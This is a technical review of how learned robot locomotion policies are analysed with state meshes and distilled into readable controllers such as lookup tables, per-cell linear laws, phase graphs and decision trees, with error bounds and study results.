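In the hopper's finest mesh, about 20 per cent of the points received about 90 per cent of the transitions, not counting falls. Gillen and Byl calculated this by summing the columns of the transition matrix. This method weights every starting state equally, however rarely the robot visits it, so the hopper may use even fewer states in its usual gait.

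Gillen and Byl plotted the mesh along the three directions in which the states varied most, which accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variance. The states from which 99 per cent of the falls occurred formed a single cluster. Gillen and Byl suggest training the policy further to avoid this region, or using such a plot to improve the design of a real robot.

The small mesh made it easier to see where this hopper fell, but the hopper still lasted only about a hundred hops on average.

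### From matrices to neural networks

Gillen, Ozmen and Byl extended the method to neural networks in *Direct Random Search for Fine Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), a study that is also a chapter of Gillen's thesis. They took networks from a public collection, each trained with one of six deep reinforcement learning algorithms, and adjusted all the weights of each network by random search. One of the algorithms was proximal policy optimization, which Talele and Byl had used for their biped.

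The search worked much as it had for matrices. Each network went through 200 rounds of 128 runs, or 25,600 runs in all, which took minutes on a desktop processor. The two runs in each pair started from the same conditions, so that luck at the start would not decide which scored better. Adjusting only some of the weights gave slightly worse results and saved almost no training.

For the dimension D, Gillen and colleagues used the average of the lower and upper estimates. They also tried combining the dimension with the return as a separate term, but they had to tune its weight carefully, whereas dividing the return by D required no tuning. Division works only when the return is positive. Dividing a negative return by a larger D brings the score closer to zero, which rewards more complicated motion, so they multiplied negative returns by D instead.

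They tested the method on four robots in PyBullet, a different simulator with heavier robots and more realistic torque limits. For each robot, the table gives the range of average dimensions over the six networks.

| Robot | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 2.55 to 6.09 | 1.21 to 3.85 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.19 to 5.17 | 2.40 to 3.46 |
| Hopper | 2.85 to 5.12 | 2.24 to 3.12 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2.65 to 7.17 | 2.15 to 6.87 |

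The dimension fell for all 24 networks, but by widely varying amounts. It fell from 7.17 to 3.35 for one Ant network, but only from 7.14 to 6.87 for another. The return rose in 14 cases and fell in 10, by at most about 8 per cent.

This comparison understates the return lost by lowering the dimension, because part of the gain came from the random search itself. Gillen and colleagues also ran the same search with the ordinary reward, and it raised nearly every network's return. Compared with those results, dividing by the dimension gave a lower return for 17 of the 24 networks. The largest loss was about 11 per cent, similar to the losses for linear policies.

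Random search with the ordinary reward also greatly reduced falls. One Walker2D network fell in about 43 per cent of 300 runs before the search and in 4 per cent afterwards. Gillen and colleagues suggest that the robots became more robust because their motion had fewer dimensions, but they leave the question open. Their fall counts cannot be used to settle it, because they come from the search whose reward did not include the dimension.

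They also tried the method on a simulated robot arm. When the arm had to reach a target and stay there, the original network made the hand shake, which the reward did not penalise. After training with the dimension term, the hand moved smoothly and earned the same reward in the runs they compared. In a harder task, sliding a block to a target, the average penalty rose from 22 to 41 with the dimension term.

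Gillen and colleagues measured the dimension of individual runs for these networks but did not build meshes of the states reachable under pushes. They therefore showed the tenfold reduction in mesh size only for linear policies for the hopper.

### Other ways to reward regular motion

The mesh dimension is one of several measures of regularity that researchers have built into training. Young and Pugeault, who found chaos in learned walkers, tried to remove it through training. Their algorithm learns a model of the robot, uses it to predict three possible futures from the same starting point, and penalises the policy when these differ. The walking policy's return stayed at about 950. Small differences between two motions doubled every 4.9 time steps instead of every 4.3, so the gait was still clearly chaotic. The effect was much larger on a policy that only had to stand.

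*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) rewards a policy more when a second network can accurately predict each action from the previous one and from the robot's states before and after it. On several simulated robots, including a model of the Unitree H1 humanoid, the paper reports more cyclical actions, higher returns and greater robustness to noise than with earlier methods. If so, regular motion does not always lower the return. The paper does not measure mesh dimension, however, and predictable actions do not guarantee a small set of reachable states.

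*Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach, rewarding a robot for seeking out instability that it can control. The reward was not designed to make motion easier to mesh. With this reward alone, simulated robots learned to right themselves and stay upright. A robot that lies motionless has a very low dimension but little instability to control, so this reward avoids the weakness that let Gillen and Byl's walkers stand still.

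### Does the changed policy explain the original?

A mesh describes the policy that produced it, so the five-point mesh of the retrained HalfCheetah can't be used to analyse the earlier policy, which needed 10,000 points for a run of the same length. Gillen and Byl acknowledge that dividing by the dimension in some sense turns the task into "a completely different problem".

This need not matter if the new policy replaces the old one, because the engineer then analyses the controller that runs the robot and accepts a somewhat lower return. Designers who use hybrid zero dynamics make a similar trade-off, but they choose the low-dimensional surface themselves, while Gillen and Byl's reward only encourages the robot to find one.

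Retraining produces a different policy, which matters if the original is the one that needs explaining. After an accident with a deployed robot, investigators would want to know which states led that robot to fall. A retrained policy may avoid those states or fall from others, so they would have to mesh the original policy, however large its mesh.

The retrained policy could still provide clues about the original if the two behaved much alike. Starting from the same weights is weak evidence that they do, since 250 rounds were enough to turn a running gait into a five-step cycle and to stop some walkers altogether. Similar returns are weak evidence too, because very different gaits can earn the same return. Gillen and Byl compared returns, dimensions and failure rates, but they did not report how often the two policies chose similar actions or fell from the same states. One could test for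 similarity by starting both policies from the same states and applying the same pushes. If they mostly fell in the same cases, the dangerous states in the smaller mesh would be a sensible place to start looking for the original's weaknesses.

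## Can the mesh itself serve as the controller?

A mesh like the one Talele and Byl built for their push-trained biped cannot run the robot on its own, because it contains no motor commands. It records only the robot's states when the left foot lands and which state follows each one. The network sets new torques every 0.008 seconds and a cycle lasts about 0.5 seconds, so the network gives about 60 commands between one mesh point and the next, or some 250 separate torques for the four motors.

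Storing the 60 commands with each mesh point and replaying them would not solve the problem. Suppose a push comes 0.1 seconds after the foot lands. The network receives the disturbed state within 0.008 seconds and adjusts all its later commands. A robot replaying a stored sequence would continue it unchanged until its left foot landed again. Storing a separate sequence for every push would not help either, since there is no way to predict at landing which push will come.

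An engineer could use the mesh only to choose among existing controllers, which would still calculate the torques. Without other controllers, the mesh must either be fine enough to store an action for every reading or have a simple control law in each cell that calculates the action.

### Choosing among existing controllers

Byl and her collaborators used meshes to make control decisions long before anyone meshed a learned policy. Byl and Tedrake (2008) meshed the states of a motorised compass walker just after each footfall and used the mesh to find a good step-to-step policy for terrain that was complex but known in advance. In later work, the robot selects one of several controllers at each mesh point, and that controller computes the torques until the robot reaches the next mesh point.

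The selection rule comes from *value iteration*, a standard method for decisions with uncertain outcomes. It needs a mesh that records the next point j for every combination of mesh point i, controller ξ and disturbance γ. In the version that Talele uses, each mesh point has a value V(i) that satisfies

V(i) = max_ξ Σ_γ P(γ) [R(j) + αV(j)]

Here P(γ) is the probability of disturbance γ. The reward R(j) is 0 if j is the fallen state and 1 otherwise, and the fallen state has a value of 0. The factor α, which Talele sets to 0.99, makes later steps count slightly less than earlier ones. The program starts with every value at zero, calculates the right-hand side for all mesh points, replaces the old values with the results and repeats this until the values stop changing. At each mesh point, the robot then uses the controller with the largest sum.

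The two-state robot that was either steady (A) or stumbling (B) shows what such a rule can achieve. Its chance of a push is 10 per cent per step. Suppose it has a second controller, which takes short steps:

| Controller | From A, no push | From A, push | From B, no push | From B, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long steps | A | B | A | falls |
| Short steps | A | falls | A | B |

Starting from state A, the robot lasts 110 steps on average if it always takes long steps, and 10 if it always takes short ones. In the first round of value iteration, long steps score 1 and short steps 0.9 in state A, while short steps score 1 and long steps 0.9 in state B. The rule is therefore to take long steps when steady (A) and short steps when stumbling (B), and a robot that follows it never falls. The values of both states settle at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

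With this α, a step 500 steps ahead counts less than a hundredth as much as the next one. The rule therefore mainly guards against falls in the next few hundred steps, and may not be the rule that gives the longest expected walk.

Simulated bipeds have gained almost as much as the robot in this example. In *Switching policies for metastable walking*, Saglam and Byl let a five-link biped on random slopes switch between two very different controllers. It took over 10 million times as many steps before failing as with either controller alone. The switching rule needed only the robot's current state and the approximate slope of the next step. *Robust Policies via Meshing for Metastable Rough Terrain Walking* (Saglam and Byl, 2014) extended the method to a larger set of controllers and to errors in both the perceived slope and the measured state. Switching made the robot more stable even when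 it could not see the ground ahead, and much more stable when it could. Saglam's later work on switching between HZD controllers showed the same pattern.

### Talele and Byl's push study

Talele applied value iteration to pushes instead of slopes. The five-link biped had three gaits, with strides of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 metres, each optimised to use little energy. A conventional feedback controller made the joints follow the selected gait, and the robot could switch gaits at every step. In a second set of three gaits, the robot kept both feet on the ground for the first fifth of the step. Talele then made all six gaits available. The table gives the results for a 20 per cent chance of a push in each step, with a mesh threshold of 0.6.

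| Gaits available | Mesh points | Expected steps before a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Three with one foot on the ground throughout | 779 | 103 |
| Three that begin with both feet on the ground | 2,244 | 497 |
| All six | 10,603 | 2,442 |

Talele attributes the gain from combining the sets to the larger choice of gaits, which makes it more likely that one will keep the robot from falling after a push. The combined mesh is about 3.5 times as large as the two separate meshes put together, probably because switching between the two kinds of gait leads to states that neither set reaches alone. Building it took about 1.8 million simulated steps (10,603 points × 29 disturbances × 6 gaits).

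All three figures include switching, so they do not show how long the robot would have lasted with a single gait. Starting with both feet down also takes more energy. The robot used about 80 per cent more energy to cover the same distance with the second set than with the first.

A rule computed for one disturbance profile could fail if the real pushes follow another. Talele tested this by drawing random probabilities for the 28 pushes, scaling them to a total of between about 5 and 20 per cent, and recomputing the best rule for each profile. The best gait changed at no more than about 3 per cent of the mesh points. Talele concludes that a rule based on the wrong statistics will perform almost as well as the best one. This is reassuring for moderate changes, but each random profile spreads the probability over all 28 pushes, so the test does not cover a robot that is pushed almost always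 in one way, such as just after the foot lands.

The upper level of the resulting controller is a readable table of 10,603 rows, each with the name of a gait. An engineer can see why a row has its gait by comparing the six sums that value iteration calculated for it. In Talele's case the lower level is readable too, because the joints follow planned curves. If the gaits were six neural networks instead, the engineer could still explain why the robot switched to network 4, but not why network 4 bends the knee.

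Saglam and Byl point out that their work before 2015 always assumed that the low-level controllers already existed. This assumption does not hold for a mesh-based policy extracted from a single network, because the network is the only low-level controller and the policy is meant to replace it.

### Storing the network's actions in a table

To replace the network, a mesh has to cover states in the middle of a step as well as those at landing. For each cell, a program would record the torques that the network outputs there. The robot would then find the cell that contains its current state and apply the stored torques.

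Using the mesh as the controller would mean going back to storing the policy in a table. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) recounts that the first reinforcement learning algorithms did this. Larger tables are more accurate, but complex systems need such fine tables that they exhaust the computer's memory, a problem that neural networks avoid. Unlike those early tables, a table extracted from a trained network needs entries only for the cells that the robot visits.

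It is possible to calculate how far the stored action can differ from the network's. Suppose the cells are the boxes of Gillen and Byl, with sides of length d in a state space of n dimensions, and the table stores the network's action at the centre c of each box. A state s in the box differs from c by at most d/2 in each of its n numbers, so by Pythagoras' theorem

‖s − c‖ ≤ √(n(d/2)²) = d√n/2

Suppose also that the policy π has a *Lipschitz constant* L, which means that its action never changes by more than L times the distance between two states. Then

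‖π(s) − π(c)‖ ≤ L‖s − c‖ ≤ L·d·√n/2

If the table instead stores the action from the first state the robot visited in the box, that state and the robot's current state may lie in opposite corners, so the bound doubles.

For a linear policy, L is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and a computer can calculate it exactly. For a network, multiplying the corresponding factors of all the layers gives a value that is usually far too high. Even with a good value of L, keeping the error bound low can require very small boxes. Talele and Byl's policy reads 13 numbers, so boxes with sides of 0.1 give an error of up to 0.18L. If L were 100 newton-metres per unit of distance, the error could reach 18 newton-metres, on a robot whose motors produce at most 100. Reducing that limit to 1 newton-metre would require boxes with sides about 18 times shorter.

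The number of extra cells this requires depends on the mesh dimension. The landing states of the push-trained biped had a dimension of about 3.25. Following the motion between landings adds roughly one more, since a moving point traces out a line. With a dimension of about four, a mesh 18 times finer has about 100,000 times as many cells. This is far fewer than a grid over all 13 dimensions would need, but the table would still be too long for anyone to read in full.

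The bound also applies only to single actions. A small error in one torque slightly changes the next state, so the next action starts from a different state. In the walking policy for which Young and Pugeault measured chaos, small differences doubled about every 4.3 time steps. At that rate, a difference would grow about 16,000-fold over 60 readings if nothing limited it. A robot controlled by the table would soon be in a different state from one controlled by the network, however fine the boxes. The robot controlled by the table might still walk equally well, because chaotic gaits can stay within a bounded region, but one would have to test this by running it.

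A table also removes the feedback within each box, because every state in a box gets the same torques. The cheetah that Gillen and Byl retrained to repeat its motion every five time steps is an extreme example. Its mesh has five points, so the table would contain only five actions. As long as the cheetah stayed in those five boxes, the table would replay the actions in a loop and would not correct any deviation smaller than a box. Some motions are stable enough without these corrections. If this one were not, small errors would grow until the cheetah left the boxes and reached a state for which the table had no entry.

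### States outside the mesh

Missing entries would be a problem for any robot that uses such a table, because the simulation that builds it covers a limited list of disturbances. A stronger push, a worn joint or a softer floor can take the robot to a box that the simulation never reached. The robot can also hit a missing entry in an ordinary state. In 13 dimensions, 8,192 boxes meet at every corner, so a tiny sensor error near a corner can make the robot look up an empty box.

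The robot could use the nearest cell that has an entry. If that cell's centre is at distance r, the action differs from the network's by at most Lr, a bound that becomes less useful as r grows. Alternatively, the robot could switch back to the network. It would then keep walking as well as before, but the network would control it in the rare states where an explanation matters most. A wheeled robot could stop, but a biped that switches off its motors mid-step usually falls.

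Even Saglam's tables, which only select controllers, had to allow for errors in the robot's state. With a table of torques, the robot looks up a new action 60 times per cycle instead of once per step, so there are many more chances for a wrong choice, although each choice applies for a much shorter time.

### A linear law in each cell

A cell can hold a formula, such as a linear one, instead of a fixed action. The torques then vary with the state inside the cell, which restores some of the feedback that a table loses. A linear formula also reduces the error. If the policy is smooth and its slope changes by at most H per unit of distance, a linear formula that matches the policy's value and slope at the centre of a box has an error of at most Hr²/2 at distance r from the centre. In the corners of an n-dimensional box with side d, this bound is H·n·d²/8. Halving the side divides the bound by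 four, whereas it only halves the bound for a table.

Deproost and colleagues distilled networks into controllers of this kind. They divide the state space into *Voronoi cells*, each containing all the states closer to one reference state than to any other. A mesh with a distance threshold divides the space in the same way if every state is treated as its nearest mesh point. But Saglam and Talele add a point wherever a state is far from all existing ones, while Deproost and colleagues add one only where the linear law also imitates the network badly, so the latter's cells can be large where the policy is simple.

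Their algorithm starts with one cell and one linear law, and proceeds as follows:

1. Let the network control the system for one run. Assign each state and the network's action to the cell with the nearest reference state.
2. Train the linear law of each cell to reproduce the actions collected there.
3. At regular intervals, go through the latest run again and compare the laws with the network. If the average squared error within a cell exceeds a limit and the current state is far enough from the cell's reference state, make the current state the reference state of a new cell.
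4. Every 100 runs, compare the laws of neighbouring cells, and merge two cells if all their coefficients are similar.
5. Towards the end, stop changing the cells and only continue to train the laws.

When a cell splits or merges, the borders of its neighbours move too, so the algorithm discards the data that they had collected.

Deproost and colleagues tried this on two tasks whose state is only two numbers. In SimpleGoal, a point has to reach one corner of a square without entering a pit in the middle. In MountainCar, a weak car has to roll back and forth in a valley to gather enough speed to climb out. Because the result depends on chance, they repeated the distillation 85 times for SimpleGoal and 40 times for MountainCar, and tested each controller from 1,000 starting states.

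| Return | SimpleGoal, network | SimpleGoal, linear laws | MountainCar, network | MountainCar, linear laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.6 | 12.7 | 93.48 | 93.53 |
| Median | 17.0 | 15.4 | 93.48 | 93.48 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 8.4 | 0.08 | 1.35 |
| Lowest | −10.0 | −11.8 | 93.36 | 71.05 |

On MountainCar, the linear laws did as well as the network on average. The study's text reports a higher median for the linear laws, but its table gives the same median for both. Even the worst runs had a positive return, which means they reached the top.

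The linear laws did noticeably worse on SimpleGoal. About 14 per cent of their runs were outliers with an average return of −8, and entering the pit carries a penalty of 10. Deproost and colleagues observe that their controller fails to avoid the pit from several important states nearby, and suggest using more cells or more complex laws there. The training treats an error at the edge of the pit like an equally large error in open space, although only the first is likely to end the run. A walking robot could have similar trouble just before a foot lands.

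The best MountainCar controller has 32 cells, and it is possible to read them. For the cell whose reference state is a car at rest at position −0.592, near the bottom of the valley, the force is

F = −0.375x + 3.004v − 1.205

where x is the position and v the velocity. At the reference state this gives −0.98, which is almost full force to the left. The car is backing up the opposite slope to get a run at the hill. In a cell further right, where the car is already moving quickly towards the goal, the law gives full force to the right.

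Deproost and colleagues treat the weights as indicating how important each input is, but an input's influence also depends on its range. In the formula above, velocity has eight times the weight of position, but it never exceeds 0.07 in either direction, so it changes the force by at most about 0.21 either way. The constant term has the most influence in this cell.

The method would be harder to use for a walking robot. Deproost and colleagues warn that finding the nearest reference state becomes exponentially less efficient as the number of dimensions grows, and that "nearest" loses much of its meaning. The borders of a cell are also hard to describe, because they depend on all the neighbouring reference states. The laws would be longer too. For Talele and Byl's biped, a linear law for four torques has 56 coefficients. One law for each of the 857 landing states in the push-trained policy's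 mesh would require about 48,000 coefficients, without any cells for the rest of the cycle. An engineer could read any one law, but reading them all would be hardly easier than reading a small network.

### Dividing a gait into phases

A gait may need far fewer cells if they follow its natural phases, such as landing, support and flight. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) looked for phases in a deep network that makes the simulated HalfCheetah run. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units each and about 72,000 weights.

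They recorded 5,000 states from five runs and projected them from 17 dimensions onto a plane with a method that keeps similar states close together. They then grouped nearby states, trying every number of groups from 2 to 20, and kept the number for which the current group best predicted the next one. This gave ten groups, or phases, and a table of the transitions between them. Like a mesh, the result is a finite set of states with known transitions, but each state covers a region of similar postures.

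In phase 0 the cheetah is in the air with its legs spread. It lands on its front leg in phase 1, draws in the rear leg in phases 2 and 3, leans back in phase 4 and takes off again in phase 5. From every phase except phase 5, more than 70 per cent of transitions lead to a single next phase. Phase 5 leads back to phase 0 in 276 cases and to phase 6 in 244. On the second route, the cheetah lands once more, usually on its rear leg, and jumps again before it returns to phase 0.

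Yasui and colleagues next fitted a readable model to the network's actions in each phase. It calculates every torque as a sum of separate curves, one for each measurement:

a = f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + f₁₇(s₁₇) + b

Plotting a curve shows how the torque depends on one measurement, such as torso height. In the airborne phase 0, height and vertical speed had a strong influence, which makes sense for a robot that is about to land. Ten phases and six motors give 1,020 curves, so a summary is still necessary. Yasui and colleagues charted the average size of each measurement's contribution.

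To explain the fork at phase 5, they fitted separate models to the states that led to phase 0 and those that led to phase 6. The body's pitching speed contributed much more to the torques in the second group. They conclude that the policy uses this speed to switch between the two routes, but the evidence only shows a difference between two groups of states sorted by outcome. The body's momentum might lead to the longer route whatever the network does. One could check this by starting the simulation in phase 5 with different pitching speeds, then repeating the test with the torques held the same.

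This phase graph comes closer to a complete controller than the biped's mesh does. Most of the cheetah's phases last for only one action, so the graph doesn't leave out 60 commands between one point and the next, as the biped's mesh does. In principle, a program could determine the current phase, evaluate that phase's curves and send the resulting torques to the motors.

Yasui and colleagues do not report running their models as a controller. The models account for between 61 and 90 per cent of the variance in the network's actions, and the fit is worst in phase 1, when the front leg hits the ground. They argue that for interpretation a model need not reproduce the torques perfectly, as long as it shows which measurements matter. A controller must be more accurate, and large errors are particularly harmful at landing. The transition table comes from undisturbed runs and has no fallen state,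 so one cannot use it to calculate an expected number of steps before a fall.

A follow-up study, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, found that the first method did not give consistent phases for two other simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D. One reason was that the method could make the next phase look predictable simply by using phases so long that the robot usually stayed in the same one. The new method groups moments by the current state and action together with the next state and action, and chooses the number of phases with a score that penalises staying put:

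C = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − Pᵢᵢ) · max_{j≠i} Pᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the share of time spent in phase i, and Pᵢⱼ is the probability that phase j comes next. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for Ant, from 0.78 to 0.85 for HalfCheetah and from 0.007 to 0.023 for Walker2D.

Walker2D's gait could be regular despite its low score. If a phase lasts k time steps on average and always leads to the same next phase, both factors in the formula equal 1/k, so its score is 1/k². A perfectly regular gait whose phases last between six and seven time steps would also score about 0.023. The pictures of each phase may be more informative, since they show that Walker2D drags one leg like a rod and steps with the other.

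The new grouping is less suitable for a controller than the old one because assigning a moment to a phase requires the next state and the next action, which a running robot does not have yet. This does not matter for describing a recorded gait, which was the aim. The follow-up does not fit models to the actions within each phase and leaves interpreting them to future work.

### Has a mesh replaced a locomotion network?

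Neither of the two Santa Barbara theses on meshes of learned policies reports extracting a controller from a mesh. Talele's 2020 thesis points out that the tools could calculate how best to switch between several controllers, but it meshes each learned policy separately. Its plans for further work include allowing for uncertainty about the robot's masses and sensors, but not extracting a controller.

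Gillen proposed the extraction with Byl in 2020 and completed a thesis in 2022. Its conclusions list smaller meshes, the analysis of robustness and the fine-tuning of networks, but no mesh-based policy. One chapter builds a controller that swings up and balances a two-link pendulum by switching between a learned policy and a hand-designed one, but Gillen trained the switch instead of computing it from a mesh. The last chapter before the conclusions covers a different subject, simulators that calculate how a change in the actions would change the reward and pass this directly to the learning algorithm.

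The study of the hopper came closest to using a mesh to change a learned policy. Gillen and Byl mention value iteration as one use of meshes, and they suggest retraining the hopper to avoid its dangerous states, but they leave the retraining for future work. The hopper's policy was also a matrix, not a deep network.

In the more recent studies, Deproost and colleagues ran their extracted controllers without the network, but not on a walking robot. Yasui and colleagues analysed deep locomotion networks, but did not use their models to control the robot. None of this work takes a mesh from a deep locomotion policy and runs it in place of the network. Someone may have done so since 2022 in work outside this group of studies, but the theses and the studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that extracting such a mesh is still a goal.

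## Which other readable controllers have been distilled from locomotion networks?

Researchers have also copied networks into readable forms other than meshes, including decision trees, sums of curves, algebraic formulas and matrices. Some of these copies control simulated legged robots without the original network. They differ in what a person can learn by reading them, but most are trained in much the same way, on examples of the original network's actions.

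### Copying the teacher's actions

The simplest way to distil a network is *behavioural cloning*:

1. Let the teacher control the robot, and record the state and the teacher's action at every reading.
2. Fit the student to these pairs, so that it reproduces the recorded actions as closely as possible.
3. Let the student control the robot in the teacher's place.

Step 2 is ordinary curve fitting, which is the main reason for distilling a readable controller instead of training it directly. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms improve a policy through many tiny changes to its weights. This works badly for a decision tree, because a tiny change to one of its thresholds usually leaves the robot's action exactly as it was. Fitting a tree to a list of examples is fast and easy by comparison. (A thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), presents a way to train small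 tree policies directly, which avoids the information lost in distillation.)

The trouble starts at step 3. The student has learned only from states that the teacher visited. Its first small error takes the robot to a slightly different state, where the examples are a poorer guide and the next error is likely to be larger. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose that the student chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the states the teacher visits, that a run lasts T steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. If mistakes had no after-effects, they would add at most Tε to the expected cost. But one mistake may lead to states that no example covers, where all later actions may be wrong too, so it can cost up to T. There are T opportunities for a first mistake,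 each with a probability of about ε, which gives

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

where J is the expected cost of a whole run. With 1,000 steps and one mistake in 10,000, Tε is only 0.1, but T²ε is 100. Doubling the length of the run quadruples the bound, and Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the cost really does grow this fast.

*Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) argues that a network can learn to walk from very few examples. Close to the expert's gait, the correction a robot needs is roughly proportional to its deviation, both while a leg swings and from one foot contact to the next. If the examples cover the states just before and after each contact, the student can learn these corrections, and deviations then shrink from step to step instead of accumulating. The argument applies to small deviations, and it requires the student to match how strongly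 the expert's action changes with the robot's state. A network can do this, but a tree cannot if each leaf outputs one fixed action.

### Having the teacher label the student's states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger, which collects examples in the states that the student itself reaches:

1. Fit a first student to the teacher's runs, as in behavioural cloning.
2. Let this student control the robot, and record the states it reaches, however bad they are.
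3. Work out what the teacher would have done in each of these states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, and fit a new student to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the student that performs best in a separate test.

Step 3 is tedious for a human teacher, but a network only has to process each recorded state once. The new bound is

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + a constant

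Here ε is the average error of the best possible student on all the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. A biped's teacher cannot always recover, because a wrong torque just before touchdown may make a fall unavoidable. In that case u scales with the number of steps left in the run, which makes the bound quadratic in T again. More examples also can't reduce ε below what the student's form allows, so a formula too simple for the gait will remain a poor copy however long the procedure runs.

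Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared DAgger with behavioural cloning in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled networks from a public collection into about 40,000 students, including linear policies, decision trees and very small networks. DAgger was clearly better, both on simple control tasks and on four MuJoCo robots, among them Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The students almost always matched their teachers on the simple tasks, but on the MuJoCo robots even those trained with DAgger fell short on average.

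### Weighting mistakes by their cost

DAgger treats all the collected states alike, although an error matters far more in some than in others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER that gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the teacher's expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot first takes action a and then follows the teacher. The weight is therefore the expected return lost by taking the worst possible action. It is high in states where one mistake leads to a fall and close to zero where the choice of action barely matters. VIPER follows DAgger, except that it resamples the examples in proportion to their weights before fitting each tree.

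Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with a corridor example, in which choosing the student that makes the fewest mistakes means choosing one that earns nothing. The teacher walks left and, one position before the end, takes a side exit that earns a reward of T. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the exit, which it misses, so it earns nothing. Another student always walks right and disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, but it finds a reward only slightly smaller than T at the other end.

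On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, and DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but shows that they still do not give the best performance for their size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if a tree cannot approximate the teacher well, the resulting policy performs poorly, whatever weighting is used.

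The weighting is also hard to apply to walking, because it requires finding the worst action. That is easy when the choice is between up, down and stay, but a locomotion policy chooses several continuous torques at once. Kohler and colleagues therefore did not use the weighting for their MuJoCo robots. Sun and colleagues' penalty on disagreement at the next state has a similar aim and works with continuous actions.

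### Decision trees

At each branching point of a decision tree, the controller compares one measurement with a threshold, such as whether the torso leans forward by more than five degrees, and follows one of two branches. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds an action. The comparisons along the path explain why the robot took that action. A tree with ten levels of comparisons can have 1,024 leaves, but explaining any one action takes at most ten comparisons.

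The smallest controller in Bastani and colleagues' study has three nodes, one for a comparison and two for actions. It moves a cart to the right while balancing a pole on it, and it never dropped the pole in testing. Using a linear approximation of the physics, an automatic prover showed in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps from any starting state in a small region.

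Such proofs can find errors as well as rule them out. For a simplified version of Pong, the prover found a starting position from which a 31-node tree would miss the ball, although the tree had played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues located the bad decision, added a node at the top of the tree to override it, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. A neural network would be hard to repair this way. However, the teacher network did not make this mistake, so what one proves about a student, good or bad, doesn't carry over to its teacher.

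Running and walking require much larger trees. Bastani and colleagues distilled a HalfCheetah network into a tree of 9,757 nodes, about half of them leaves. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) limited their trees to 1,024 leaves:

| Robot | Study | Leaves | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Bastani and colleagues | about 4,900 | 4,014 | 4,189 |
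| HalfCheetah | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Swimmer | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 355 | 355 |

The larger cheetah tree kept 96 per cent of its teacher's return and the smaller one 56 per cent. The smaller tree's teacher was also much faster, so size may not be the only reason for the gap. The Walker2d controller kept less than half of its teacher's return. Its return varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,061, probably because it fell early in some of them. The controller for Swimmer, a chain of links that moves through a fluid and can't fall over, kept all of its teacher's return.

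A tree of this kind divides the state space into boxes with one fixed action each, like a table of actions stored on a mesh, except that the boxes can differ in size. Walking depends on combinations of measurements, such as lean together with forward speed, so the boundary between two actions can be slanted. The tree can only approximate such a boundary with many small boxes.

Ringer and Tokic also tried to make their trees smaller. Their pruning algorithm counts how often the controller passes through each node, removes the least used ones, and runs the task again. If the return has dropped too far, it puts the nodes back and tries a smaller group. The check is necessary because some rarely used nodes are essential. In a walking robot these would presumably include the nodes that help it recover from a push, so the test runs used for pruning should include pushes.

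Pruning worked well on simple tasks. In one of them, a spacecraft-landing game, a smaller tree sometimes did better than a larger one. The return fell from about 237 with 1,024 leaves to 137 with 121 leaves, then rose to 206 with 32 leaves. The standard deviations are around 100 or more, so part of this pattern may be chance.

Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, tackled the problem of slanted boundaries by giving the tree a better measurement. Their task is the inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a cart. It is far simpler than walking, with four state numbers, a single force and no impacts. They combined the pole's angle θ and its angular velocity into one number, which they call "pole urgency":

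P = θ + K θ̇

A pole that leans to the right but is already swinging back has low urgency, which a tree can detect with a single comparison. With urgency as an extra input, a tree of at most seven levels balanced the pole for 1,000 time steps in all 50 test runs. The training data included the teacher's recoveries after random noise added to its actions drove the pole close to falling. These recoveries supply some of the unusual states that DAgger would get from the student's own mistakes.

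The tree could apply only a limited set of forces, so it switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right. This would wear out a real motor, but the tree's return did not reflect it. Fifty successful runs do not prove stability, though Al-Tamari and Kadour say they proved a form of it because the pole's swing stayed within fixed limits. Their figures also conflict, because they report that the pole swings to about 0.5 radians on either side, but a run ends if it leans by more than 0.209 radians. The work was a student seminar project, and is more useful for the idea of the combined measurement than as evidence of stability.

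### Linear policies

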